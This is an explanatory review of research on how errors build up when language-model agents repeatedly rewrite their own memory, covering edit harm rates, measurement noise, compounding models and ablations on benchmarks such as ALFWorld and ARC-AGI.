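# Error accumulation in agents that update their own memory

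## What is a self-updating agent memory, and how could its errors build up?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task step by step. It reads an observation, chooses an action such as a command or a search, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Some agents also learn from one task to the next by editing stored text, while the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed. The text that an agent stores between tasks and reads again later is its memory, and an agent that revises this text from its own experience has a self-updating memory. This approach suits developers who use a commercial model they cannot retrain, and it leaves a record that a person can read.

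A memory also lets mistakes last. An ordinary agent loses a wrong conclusion when the task ends, but an agent with a memory may write it down and read it on every later task. After hundreds of updates, the memory may hold many such mistakes, some of which may have grown out of earlier ones. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to run agents long enough to see whether this happens.

### The update loop

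In ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, an agent is told, for example, to chill a tomato or move a knife to a cutting board. It types commands to find the object, use an appliance and finish the job. Suppose it has just attempted a group of heating tasks. Each attempt leaves a trajectory, which is the record of the agent's actions, the observations that came back, and the outcome. A model (the same one or another) reads the trajectories, finds that the successful attempts went to the microwave early, and proposes an edit, or one change to the memory: "Heat tasks should check microwave before oven." The system writes this line into memory. On the next heating task, the line is in the agent's prompt, and the agent opens the microwave first.

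The wording of that edit comes from *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who recorded it while training an ALFWorld agent from batches of past trajectories. By a model's estimate, the edit helped in the first two batches and mostly hurt in later ones. By then, a simpler version of their system had already accepted it permanently.

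Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, write the loop in two lines. After *t* rounds the agent is a pair $(f, H_t)$, where $f$ is the fixed model and $H_t$ is the editable material around it, which they call the harness. The agent attempts a batch of tasks and produces evidence $D_t$. An updating procedure $e$ then turns the evidence into a change:

$$\Delta H_t = e(H_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad H_t = \mathrm{Apply}(H_{t-1}, \Delta H_t)$$

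The old memory $H_{t-1}$ affects the new one in three ways, not all of which are clear from the notation. Any part that the edit leaves alone carries over. The updating procedure also reads the old memory before proposing an edit. Finally, the old memory shapes the evidence $D_t$, because the agent follows that memory while gathering the evidence. For example, an agent that always tries the microwave first produces few trajectories that could show the oven to be the better choice. An error can therefore persist through the first path and influence the next edit through the other two.

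A memory affects an agent's behavior only if the agent reads it and follows it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that also covers memory in forms other than text, treats retrieval as separate from forming and revising a memory. In the harness study, Lin and colleagues found that a weak model, Qwen3-32B, loaded the skills available to it only 25% of the time, against about 96% for strong models. When an agent loads its skills so rarely, a flat score is poor evidence of whether its memory is good or bad.

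### What the agent edits, and how often

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work. Its agent writes a short reflection after a failed attempt and reads it when it tries the same task again, keeping at most the last three. The agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of retries. Its updating is accept-all, meaning that the loop writes every well-formed edit into memory without testing its effect. Two months later, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that plays Minecraft and saves each program it writes only after a separate GPT-4 call has judged the program's task complete. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried lessons from one task to different ones. More recent systems manage larger texts with more elaborate procedures. *Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), keeps a "playbook"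 of numbered items, each with a tally of how often it helped or misled. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has a second model edit a skill document from batches of scored attempts, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a validation set.

Early work hoped that memory would help agents improve. Wang and colleagues wrote that because new programs in Voyager build on old ones, the library "compounds the agent's abilities rapidly". Apart from the check a program must pass before it is added to the library, nothing in that mechanism favours correct programs over faulty ones.

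These systems edit prompts, lessons or skill libraries. A prompt is the standing instruction that the agent reads on every task, so a bad line in it affects every task. Lessons are short, separate statements, like the microwave rule, and an editor can change one without changing the rest. ExpeL gives each new lesson a count of two, adds one when the model upvotes or edits it, subtracts one for a downvote, and deletes the lesson at zero. A skill library holds procedures, in text or code, that the agent can reuse. Voyager retrieves the five most relevant skills for each new task. A faulty skill has no effect until the agent uses it for a task, though any larger program that builds on it can inherit the fault. SkillOpt's "skill" is a single document of roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that goes into the agent's context before it starts work, so errors in it act like errors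 in a prompt.

Methods also differ in when they update the memory. ACE edits it after every task. SkillOpt edits after each batch, a group of tasks or trajectories used for one round of changes. ExpeL gathers all its experience first, then extracts lessons from it. Over 400 tasks, updating after each task means 400 revisions, updating after batches of eight means 50, and a single pass over all the experience means one. Frequent updates let the agent use its experience sooner, but each is based on less evidence, and each is another chance to make a mistake.

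Even a memory built from the whole pool can be the product of many edits. During extraction, ExpeL's model works through the pool a few trajectories at a time and revises its list as it goes, including by downvoting entries. Yang and colleagues, in the study behind the microwave edit, class ExpeL as a single-shot method that cannot undo what it has written, which fits the finished agent but not the extraction stage.

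### Four outcomes that look alike

Most of the long-run evidence comes from a few test suites. ALFWorld has six types of chore, and ScienceWorld has text-based science tasks such as growing a plant, wiring a circuit or heating a substance. WebShop is a mock online store in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles in which the solver works out, from a few examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a version called ARC-AGI Stream, which gives an agent puzzles from six known families. It can also supply correct solutions, so that a bad memory can't be the result of bad experience.

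On any of these, a disappointing learning curve has at least four readings:

- **Plateau.** New edits stop helping, and the score levels off without falling. When Shinn and colleagues tried Reflexion on 100 WebShop requests, they stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were no use to it.
- **Accumulation.** Harmful edits pile up and their costs add, but none affects the next. The hundredth edit is no more likely to be bad than the first.
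- **Compounding.** Existing errors make later edits worse. The microwave rule leads the agent to gather lopsided evidence, say, and a model then generalises the rule to tasks where it is wrong.
- **Forgetting after a change of tasks.** The agent moves from heating to cleaning, and lessons about cleaning overwrite or crowd out those about heating. The cleaning score may be rising all the while.

Whether errors accumulate or compound matters for a long-running agent, because good edits can outpace damage more easily when its rate is constant than when it is growing. Telling any of these patterns apart fairly requires using the same tasks at every point. The harness study scores each task as it arrives, which is realistic, but a run of hard tasks then looks the same as a deteriorating memory. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in EvoPathBench, a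 benchmark of trading tasks. It freezes the memory at successive checkpoints and tests a read-only copy on held-out tasks that weren't used to produce the edits.

**The no-memory baseline** is the same agent's score with its memory switched off or left at its starting state. Comparing against it shows whether the memory helps, and whether a plateau in the score is a sustained gain or no gain. EvoPathBench uses both forms of the baseline, and they can disagree. On unseen tasks similar to the training ones, an agent using SkillOpt scored 0.763 higher than an agent that never updated, on the benchmark's own scale. Yet switching off its memory at test time barely changed its held-out score, which was 0.032 higher without the memory. An agent using another method, SkillBoost, scored 1.597 higher than the agent that never updated, and lost 1.238 when its memory was switched off. Only SkillBoost's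 gain can be attributed to its memory text with any confidence.

A score below the baseline shows that the memory does harm, but not that the harm built up, because a single edit can cause it. In the ACE paper, Zhang and colleagues followed an agent on AppWorld, a suite of tasks in simulated phone and office apps. The agent's model rewrote the entire memory at every step. At step 60, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent managed with no memory.

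**The run's own peak** is the score from which decline is measured, and a drop from it is the first sign of accumulation to look for. Comparing the final score with the peak can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with the baseline, the score without memory. In one of the ARC-AGI Stream experiments, Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, the agent solved 20 of 50 puzzles without memory, 29 at its best, and 24 at the end, so it finished four puzzles above the baseline but five below the peak. However, the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so some drop from it is expected even if the memory stays equally good. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 39 puzzles without memory, 40 at its best, and 34 at the end. Comparing the 34 with the baseline of 39 is more informative than comparing it with the peak of 40.

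**Comparing one pass with repeated updates** on the same experience separates the effect of updating from the quality of the material. Zhang and colleagues took 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve unaided and had it write a memory from its correct solutions. This process, called consolidation, rewrites past trajectories or lessons into shorter general ones. After a single pass over all the solutions, the model still solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. After ten rounds of updating the memory one puzzle at a time, it solved 10. The gap was smaller across ten repeat runs, at about 70% solved after the single pass and 56% after repeated updates. Both methods used the same solutions, so the updating must have caused the gap.

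This comparison suggests that errors compound, but does not prove it. Piecemeal updating gives a model more chances to make independent mistakes (accumulation), and also makes it read its earlier mistakes while writing the next edit (compounding). Separating these effects requires hiding the existing memory from the model that writes the edits. Zhang and colleagues also did this, and the result depended on how often the memory changed.

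**Retesting earlier tasks** after the agent has moved on detects forgetting. EvoPathBench gives an agent two learning episodes from one family of trading tasks, then three from other families. It tests the agent on the same episode from the first family after the second learning episode and again after the fifth. The loss is the drop in score, or zero if the score held or rose. Because chance drops count and chance rises do not, even an agent with no memory to lose shows some apparent forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore subtract the loss of the agent that never updates. Seven of the eight methods that maintain a memory had a lower average loss than that agent; SkillOpt was the exception. Each run had only five updates, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen over hundreds.

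Forgetting of this kind cannot explain the decline on the 19 puzzles, because the agent received no new tasks and got worse at the same problems its memory described. Zhang and colleagues give a second reason to distinguish these errors from forgetting. Mixing old and new tasks is a standard way to reduce forgetting when a neural network learns a series of tasks. But in their ALFWorld runs, batches that mixed types of chore produced worse memories than batches of a single type, because the model merged lessons that did not belong together. The faulty memories they inspected also contained confident rules that had never been true, which lost information alone would not explain.

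## How often does a single edit do harm?

The agent's score on the 19 ARC-AGI puzzles fell over ten rounds of updating, so the final score doesn't show how much harm any one edit did. In *EVOGUARD*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured edits one at a time. They gave each of ALFWorld's six families of chores its own skill, a short document of advice. After each task, a small model, Qwen3-4B, read a current skill and the record of that attempt, then rewrote the whole document. The researchers scored each new version against the version it came from.

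Of 1,137 rewrites, 42.2% scored below their parent, 7.7% tied and 50.0% scored higher. Success rate fell by at least 10 points in 7.7% of rewrites and rose by at least 10 in 11.3%. The team also used reinforcement learning to train a second copy of Qwen3-4B to write skills, but 40.0% of its 900 rewrites still scored below their parent. The difference between 42.2% and 40.0% is small enough to be chance.

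For each task, the researchers drew the parent skill at random from a growing pool. If they had always picked the top scorer, they would often have picked a skill that had scored well by luck, and its rewrites would have looked worse than they were. Random choice avoids that bias, but it also means the 42.2% harm rate describes edits to an ordinary skill. A good skill has more to lose, so its harm rate may be higher. The 42.2% also covers rewrites of the empty skill, which had no advice to make worse.

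Stronger models can end up with harmful skills too. *EVISKILL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 211 ScienceWorld tasks. The model solved 76.3% with no skill and 76.8% with a model-written skill that stayed fixed. With skills that three existing methods had developed from experience, it solved 67.3%, 65.4% and 54.5%. The largest drop from the no-skill score, about 22 points, is far too large to be chance. On ALFWorld, the same three methods all raised GPT-5.5's score above its no-skill level. These figures show the net effect of many edits rather than of a single edit.

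### How much of the spread is noise?

Wang and colleagues set aside 100 private tasks for each ALFWorld family and never used them to write skills. The agent attempted each task once with each skill, and the skill's utility was the percentage of tasks solved. The standard error of that percentage is at most 5 points, when the agent solves about half the tasks. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of up to about 7 points. Testing parent and child skills on the same tasks usually reduces this error, because a hard task tends to lower both scores.

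That noise is large relative to changes of this size. If two equally good skills each solved half of all tasks and their scores were independent, one would trail the other by 10 points or more about 9% of the time. This is the worst case, but it exceeds the 7.7% of rewrites that lost that much. Another 81% of rewrites moved the score by less than 10 points in either direction. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose between skills, they discarded pairs that close because the labels were "dominated by estimation noise".

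Still, some of the spread reflects real differences between skills. Given only the text of two skills, the trained model picked the higher scorer in 86.3% of parent–child pairs that were not in its training data, and nobody can predict the luck of a single run from a skill's text. If the researchers left close pairs out of this test as well, the figure applies only to clear differences. The safest reading of the 42.2% is that a rewrite was nearly as likely to lower the score as to raise it, not that 42.2% of edits truly made the skill worse.

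Scores for other kinds of agent are just as noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

Measuring the effect of one edit therefore takes many repeats. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent found and confirmed an edit on practice tasks, then attempted tasks it had never seen, with 48 random seeds for each. It completed 45.2% of attempts with the edit and 41.6% without it, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2). Among matched attempts, the edit turned 15.5% from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure. At these rates, 100 matched attempts would give a standard error of about 5 points, which is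 larger than the gain.

Although this edit was good, the agent's success rate fell on 29% of the tasks. Some of those declines are due to chance, but an average can hide real losses. On one legal classification test in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), optimising the prompt changed the number of correct answers by one, while 13 to 17 of the 49 individual outcomes changed.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found such losses even among edits that had raised an agent's average validation score. With the model DeepSeek-V4, the share of previously solved problems that the edited skill failed ranged from 2.5% on ALFWorld to 42.8% on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about office documents. An unchanged skill would also fail some of these problems by chance when rerun, so the higher figure probably overstates the damage.

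### Where the harm falls

An edit can do harm even on the tasks that prompted it. Zhou and colleagues tested edits that a method called Trace2Skill had drawn from trajectories. They applied each edit alone and reran the tasks it came from. Some edits raised the success rate, some left it unchanged and some lowered it.

Harm can also fall on tasks that only resemble the original. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, studied this before designing a test for new lessons. Their agent summed up each completed task as a free-form lesson, such as a rule or a reminder. They compared the agent with and without the lesson on four groups of tasks:

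- the original task and slight variations of it
- new tasks that call for the same behaviour
- lookalike tasks that call for different behaviour
- tasks from the agent's past that it had already solved

The lesson's effect on each task was the agent's score with the lesson in memory minus its score without it, measured over repeated attempts where chance affects the score. The lesson's effect on a group of tasks was the average of these differences.

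Many lessons raised scores on new tasks that called for the same behaviour but lowered them on lookalike tasks. The researchers rated how clearly each lesson stated when it applied, and the broad, unconditional ones did more harm on both the lookalikes and the solved tasks. When the team added lessons to memory one after another, errors built up even though they kept only lessons that had helped on their original task.

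In one case from the team's later experiments, an agent working with a calendar app learned to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule raised the score by 10.4 points on the tasks it was meant for. But the agent also followed it when the user wanted to create a second event, cancel an event or change only a reminder. The rule failed on 3 of 16 tasks chosen to expose such mistakes, and it lowered scores on previously solved tasks by 2.7 points.

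The rule was sound, but its scope was too wide. Tang and colleagues narrowed it to cases where exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points, the failures fell from 3 to 0, and the loss on solved tasks fell to 0.8 points. They chose this case as an illustration, and zero failures in only 16 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17%. In the preliminary study, however, narrowing also repaired many other lessons that were both useful and harmful.

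Edits that help on their target tasks but do harm elsewhere seem to be common. In one run, the team tested 380 candidate edits and rejected 101 because they did too much harm elsewhere, even though they had raised scores on their target tasks by more than the required 3 points. On average, the rejected edits failed on 22.8% of the tasks meant to expose their flaws. They would fail less often on everyday tasks, since the researchers had searched for likely counterexamples.

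Skills written in advance can do similar harm. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, cite an earlier benchmark in which curated skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks. They then collected 125 cases in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 failed with one skill but passed with no skill or a similar one. Few of the skills at fault were obviously irrelevant, so an agent that skips irrelevant skills would still load most of them. In 86 of the cases, the agent implemented a required part of the task wrongly or left it out, often influenced by a skill that looked suitable.

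If excess guidance is part of the problem, removing text should often help more than adding it. The edit log in *SkillMOO* (2026), a system that optimises skills for software engineering, is consistent with this. Removing skills improved the pass rate in 13 of 16 cases, while adding them improved it in none of 9. This is weak evidence because the log is small and had already been filtered.

### What do such rates predict?

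A harm rate of 42% need not ruin an agent within a few dozen updates, because helpful edits offset harmful ones. Suppose each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the success rate by 2 points, regardless of earlier edits. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of edits, so after 50 edits the success rate is typically about 14 points from where it started, and is as likely to be above that point as below it. One declining run is therefore weak evidence that updating does harm in general.

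The EvoGuard experiments give rough evidence that rewriting does not steadily damage a skill. Wang and colleagues ran agents of three sizes through two sets of ALFWorld tasks, and each task family's skill went through 13 to 35 rewrites. Agents that adopted every well-formed rewrite averaged 49.5% success across the six settings, compared with 42.8% for agents with no skill. Agents that used a randomly chosen earlier version for each task averaged 50.2%. Steady damage would probably have made the newest version clearly worse than a random older one.

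Success rates on individual task families changed much more than the average did. With the largest model, on one of the two sets, accepting every rewrite raised success on cleaning tasks from 49.5% to 80.6% but cut it on heating tasks from 50.7% to 15.9%. On ScienceWorld, the agent scored 9.4% when every rewrite was accepted, slightly below the 10.2% it scored without a skill.

Edits need not be neutral on average, though, and they need not be independent. A simple equation separates these two possibilities. Let $e(t)$ be the number of points of success rate that an agent has lost to bad edits after $t$ updates:

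$$e(t+1) = (1 + r)\,e(t) + c$$

The constant $c$ is the average new loss from each update, after good edits have offset some of the bad ones. The coefficient $r$ describes what existing errors do to the next update. The loss accumulates at a steady rate if $r$ is zero and compounds if $r$ is positive. If $r$ is negative, later edits repair part of the old damage. For an agent that starts with no errors, the loss after $n$ updates is $cn$ when $r = 0$, and otherwise:

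$$e(n) = c\,\frac{(1+r)^n - 1}{r}$$

Here is the loss in points with $c = 0.5$:

| Updates | r = −0.1 | r = 0 | r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 25 | 4.6 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 42.3 |

These numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured them. The EvoGuard rewrites do not imply a $c$ of 0.5, since more of them helped than hurt. The equation also has no upper limit, so at $r = 0.02$ it gives an impossible loss of 156 points after 100 updates. It is useful for showing how much the loss depends on $r$. With the same new damage at every step, an agent may lose 5 points and level off, or lose 42 and keep falling.

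*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) contains a related model that avoids the missing limit by tracking the share $p$ of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on a new task is

$$e(p) = \min(1,\; e_0 + \kappa p)$$

where $e_0$ is its error rate with a clean memory, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly wrong memories degrade its behaviour. Some of the resulting failures pass the grader and enter memory as supposed successes. The coefficient $\kappa$ plays much the same part as $r$. At zero, a corrupted memory produces no more failures than a clean one. Above zero, wrong memories lead to more failures, which supply more wrong memories.

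There are reasons to expect that errors already in memory make a later edit more likely to do harm, and reasons to expect the opposite. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a model kept a running ledger and at each step saw only its own compressed notes from the step before. One wrong subtotal planted at the start made later totals wrong, and the number of wrong steps grew with the length of the chain. Chains with no planted error had no wrong steps. Existing errors can therefore generate new ones, but a ledger is an extreme case because every total depends on the one before it, while most lessons depend less on each other.

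A negative $r$ requires some way to find errors through use. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) describes agents for graphical interfaces that check a stored plan when they reuse it and delete plans that keep failing. Such an agent has more chances to catch a bad plan if it reuses that plan often. Ordinary rewriting might have a similar effect, since a very bad skill is easy to improve on.

The EvoGuard percentages score edits one at a time and pool rewrites of good and bad parents, so they do not determine $r$, which depends on how the two groups differ. Testing a frozen memory does not determine $r$ either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), an agent solved 40.0% of 30 AppWorld tasks with useful skills and 20.0% with harmful ones. This comparison measures the immediate harm from bad skills but not their effect on the next edit.

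Short runs are little better for estimating $r$. After 10 updates, the losses in the table for $r = 0$ and $r = 0.02$ differ by half a point, far less than the gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of the same agent. After 50 updates, the losses differ by 17 points. Estimating $r$ therefore requires runs of at least dozens of updates.

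## Does memory get worse when it is rewritten many times?

Repeated rewriting often makes a memory worse, and in several experiments it erased all the benefit of having one. It is less clear whether the damage speeds up. Zhang and colleagues did the longest runs, following memories through as many as 400 updates, which is long enough to look for such a speedup.

### Scores that rise and then fall

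Zhang and colleagues started GPT-5.4-mini with an empty memory on ScienceWorld and had it update the memory from four trajectories at a time. At every memory size they tried, the agent's score peaked at around step 20 and then declined until the run ended at step 100, sometimes falling below the no-memory baseline. One ScienceWorld memory from the study has three overlapping entries about electrical circuits, one of which begins "Some conductivity tasks MAY BE NECESSARY to avoid repeated connection loops". Entries like this take up space in the prompt but give the agent little to act on.

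The fall was steeper on WebShop, where the memory came from Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns past trajectories into reusable workflows. With a memory built from 8 examples, the agent succeeded in 64% of 50 held-out episodes. With 128 examples, it succeeded in 20%, the same as with no memory. One workflow made the agent keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and removing that workflow raised the pass rate. However, the memory was built from more experience as the updates continued, so these results mix the effects of updating with those of growth.

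A good starting memory did not prevent the decline. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 wrote a strong memory, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then kept updating it from the same trajectories. Three other models that used the memory all performed worse as the updates continued. GPT-5.4 did not continue the updates itself, so the decline may be due to the weaker editor.

Putting a capable agent in charge of the memory did not help either. In the experiment where coding agents managed their own memory for 400 steps, all four models' scores rose, peaked by step 128 and then fell. GPT-5.5 finished five puzzles below its no-memory score, and Claude Sonnet 5 finished four above. GLM 5.2 solved 11 of 50 puzzles without memory, 22 at its best and 11 at the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 14 to 20 and then down to 9. On average, the four models solved 1.5 fewer puzzles at the end than they had without memory.

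Zhang and colleagues also ran seven published memory systems and found that each one ended below its peak in at least one setting. This is a weak test because the peak is partly luck, but some of the drops, including a 50-point fall for ACE on AppWorld, are far too large to be due to luck.

### Puzzles the model had already solved

In the study's best-known result, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of 19 ARC-AGI puzzles (52.6%) after ten rounds of piecemeal memory updates, though it had solved all 19 without memory. With memory written in one pass, it still solved all or nearly all of them, even after 50 refresh rounds. Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but in the body of the paper they give about 54% as the share it still solved, which fits the 10 out of 19.

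The starting score of 100% probably overstates the model's ability. In the ten repeat runs, even the one-pass memory averaged only 70%. The researchers then widened the test to all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, on which it averaged 58.5%. If the 33 include the original 19, and the model could solve those 19 every time, the average would have been at least 79%. More likely, the 19 were puzzles that the model had happened to solve. The 56% it averaged on them with the piecemeal memory may therefore be close to its true score without memory.

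The larger set gives better evidence of decline. GPT-5.4 averaged 55.1% on the 33 puzzles after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This comparison doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the puzzles, and the 16.6-point drop is about seven times its standard error.

After one round, the average score was only 3.4 points below the no-memory score, yet GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. If the model had a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail all ten runs only about once in a thousand tries, so the memory had made these puzzles nearly impossible. The memory must also have helped with others, because the average implies that the model solved the remaining 22 about 83% of the time. By the tenth round, the model failed only two more puzzles in every run, but its success rate on the remaining 20 had dropped to about 64%.

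Some of this loss was reversible. Zhang and colleagues applied GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, to an agent using a memory from the tenth round, and the agent's score rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The optimised prompt told the model to treat its stored strategies as tentative hints and to ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning.

### Raw records as a control

If rewriting spoils good experience, an agent should do better with records of that experience than with rewritten lessons. Zhang and colleagues tested this by filling the memory with separate summaries of past trajectories, without drawing general lessons from them. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 51.6% of ALFWorld tasks without memory and 91.1% with these records. It reached 75.3% with the lessons that ACE wrote from the same experience, 69.1% with Agent Workflow Memory, and 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrites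 its whole memory at each update. These are averages over four repeats.

Results on AppWorld were more mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ACE's lessons and at most 70% with any selection of trajectories, so written lessons can be more useful than the trajectories they came from.

On ARC-AGI Stream, agents did much better with the records. GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of new puzzles without memory, 76.6% with solutions saved as code, and 70.4% with solutions saved in ordinary language. Neither kind of record became less useful as more puzzles arrived. When agents could choose, they kept examples and wrote few lessons. Agents that could not write lessons did at least as well as those that could.

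The abstract reports that agents given this choice were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate. Ten-run averages in the appendix show no such advantage. With one puzzle per update, agents with a choice scored 49.0%, compared with 43.2% for agents forced to update, but they scored 8 points lower than the forced agents with batches of eight and 3.6 points lower with batches of 32. The difference may depend on whether the agent could also read its saved examples when it solved the test puzzles.

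Long prompts are another possible cause of the decline. To test this, the researchers padded GPT-5.4's prompt with unsolved puzzles. The model's score fell from 28.2% with about 99,000 tokens of padding to 24.6% with about 790,000, a drop small enough to be chance. But it scored 38.6% without memory, about 10 points higher than with the shorter padding. If the two tests used the same settings, the first 99,000 tokens lowered the score substantially, and length could account for part of the decline in a very large memory. Length could not easily explain why the longer raw records worked better than the lessons.

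### Which part of an update does the damage?

Updating could harm a memory in three ways. The model may lose information when it first turns a solution into a lesson, its old lessons may bias the new ones, and it may spoil good lessons by rewriting them. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and change while it updated its memory. In every version, the model received the same 400 solved puzzles in the same order, one per update, and then attempted 50 new puzzles from the same families.

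| What the model could do at each update | New puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| See old lessons and rewrite them (the default) | 43.2 |
| See old lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0 |
| See old lessons, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0 |
| Add new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw solutions | 76.6 |

The default scores 33.4 points lower than the raw solutions. Turning solutions into separate lessons lowers the score by 6.6 points. Showing the model its old lessons as it writes lowers it by another 20.0, and letting the model rewrite them lowers it by the last 6.8.

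Zhang and colleagues' figures do not support their claims that forbidding rewriting recovers most of the gap and that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Switching from rewriting to adding recovers 6.8 of the 33.4 points, about a fifth of the gap, and the default score had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs. Forbidding rewriting while allowing deletion recovers 20.8 points, but part of that gain must come from deletion. The three middle scores also appear to come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

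The loss from writing the first lesson may be smaller than 6.6 points, because the 76.6% came from solutions stored as code. With solutions stored in ordinary language, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4%, almost exactly what it scored with lessons written in isolation. On these puzzles, a model could write a decent lesson from one correct solution, but problems began when it wrote the next lesson with the old ones in view.

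This is the study's best evidence that errors compound, because we would expect it if old mistakes lead to new ones. But when the memory is hidden, the model can't check whether a new lesson repeats an old one. In a version with eight puzzles per update, hiding the memory produced 4.8 times as many entries and 3.8 times as much text. The agent may have scored 70.0% partly because its memory kept more information. A fairer test would compare memories of equal size.

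Most of the harm from seeing old lessons had appeared by update 100, and the next 300 updates did not add to it. The agent that wrote without seeing them led the add-only agent by 24 points after 100 updates, 16 after 200 and 20 after 400. If errors had compounded throughout the run, this lead should have grown. In the loss equation, the pattern looks more like early damage that levels off than like a positive $r$.

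With eight puzzles per update, the agent that could see its old lessons did better, by 8 points after 100 puzzles and 2 points after 200. The other agent's memory then became too long for the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing old lessons helps the model place new material, and that this outweighs the bias when there are few updates. Their explanation is plausible, but the 2-point lead is a difference of only one puzzle out of 50.

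*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent kept an old claim despite new evidence. The agent keeps a summary of its current task, not a memory across tasks, and rewrites it after each action. At one point, the summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The model corrected the room in its rewrite but kept the claim about the pot, even after several more observations of an empty pot. The claim eventually became vague and disappeared without ever being corrected, and the mistake about the room came back. The researchers chose this episode after seeing it, so it shows that such errors can persist, but not how often.

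Memory can also get worse when a model groups experiences that do not belong together. On ARC-AGI Stream, a model that managed its own examples needed 568 of them before its collection covered all six puzzle families. Under forced updating, it had to write general lessons from eight examples at a time and often merged different families. Larger batches give the model more examples to compare. With forced updating, GPT-5.4 averaged 43.2% after 400 puzzles when it updated after each one, 47.8% with batches of eight, and 59.0% with batches of 32.

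Scores in those runs did not decline steadily either. With one puzzle per update, the average fell from 51.8% to 41.0% between the 100th and 200th puzzles, then stayed near that level. With batches of 32, it ended slightly higher than it had been after 100 puzzles. In every case, the final average was above the 38.6% that GPT-5.4 scored without memory, though only slightly with one puzzle per update.

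Sharing one memory across many kinds of task did more harm. Over a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that kept updating one memory finished a total of 203 points behind an agent that built a new memory for each task, or about 14 points per task. As judged by a model, the shared memory gained overgeneral entries about five times as fast and useless ones about 20 times as fast. The gap in bad entries widened with every task, but this would also happen if new mistakes were added at a constant rate.

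### Rewriting without new evidence

A memory can become less useful even when no bad experience is added to it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, asked six models to find problems in skills written by experts and improve the text. Each model did this 30 times in a row, each time starting from its last version. It saw the skill and a one-sentence topic but no tasks, results or judgments. Each model then worked as an agent using the skills it had rewritten.

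On SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks that come with expert skills, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite of the skills, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. Each of the six models ended 10.3 to 23.0 points below where it started. On a test of logical reasoning, average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models scored without one. Chance does not explain the SkillsBench result. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Luna through the whole benchmark 16 times with each version, and the rewritten skills did worse every time.

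Later rewrites did less damage than earlier ones. The pass rate on SkillsBench fell by about one point per rewrite between the first and fifth rewrites, and by about 0.15 points per rewrite between the fifth and thirtieth. This is the opposite of compounding, although some slowing was inevitable because a skill has only so much value to lose.

To find out what the rewrites removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the topic alone. They then split the expert skills into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and had a model judge which items survived. Across the three benchmarks, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of a model's own skills survived thirty rewrites, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. On SkillsBench, items that appeared in only some of the ten survived at rates between those of the other two groups.

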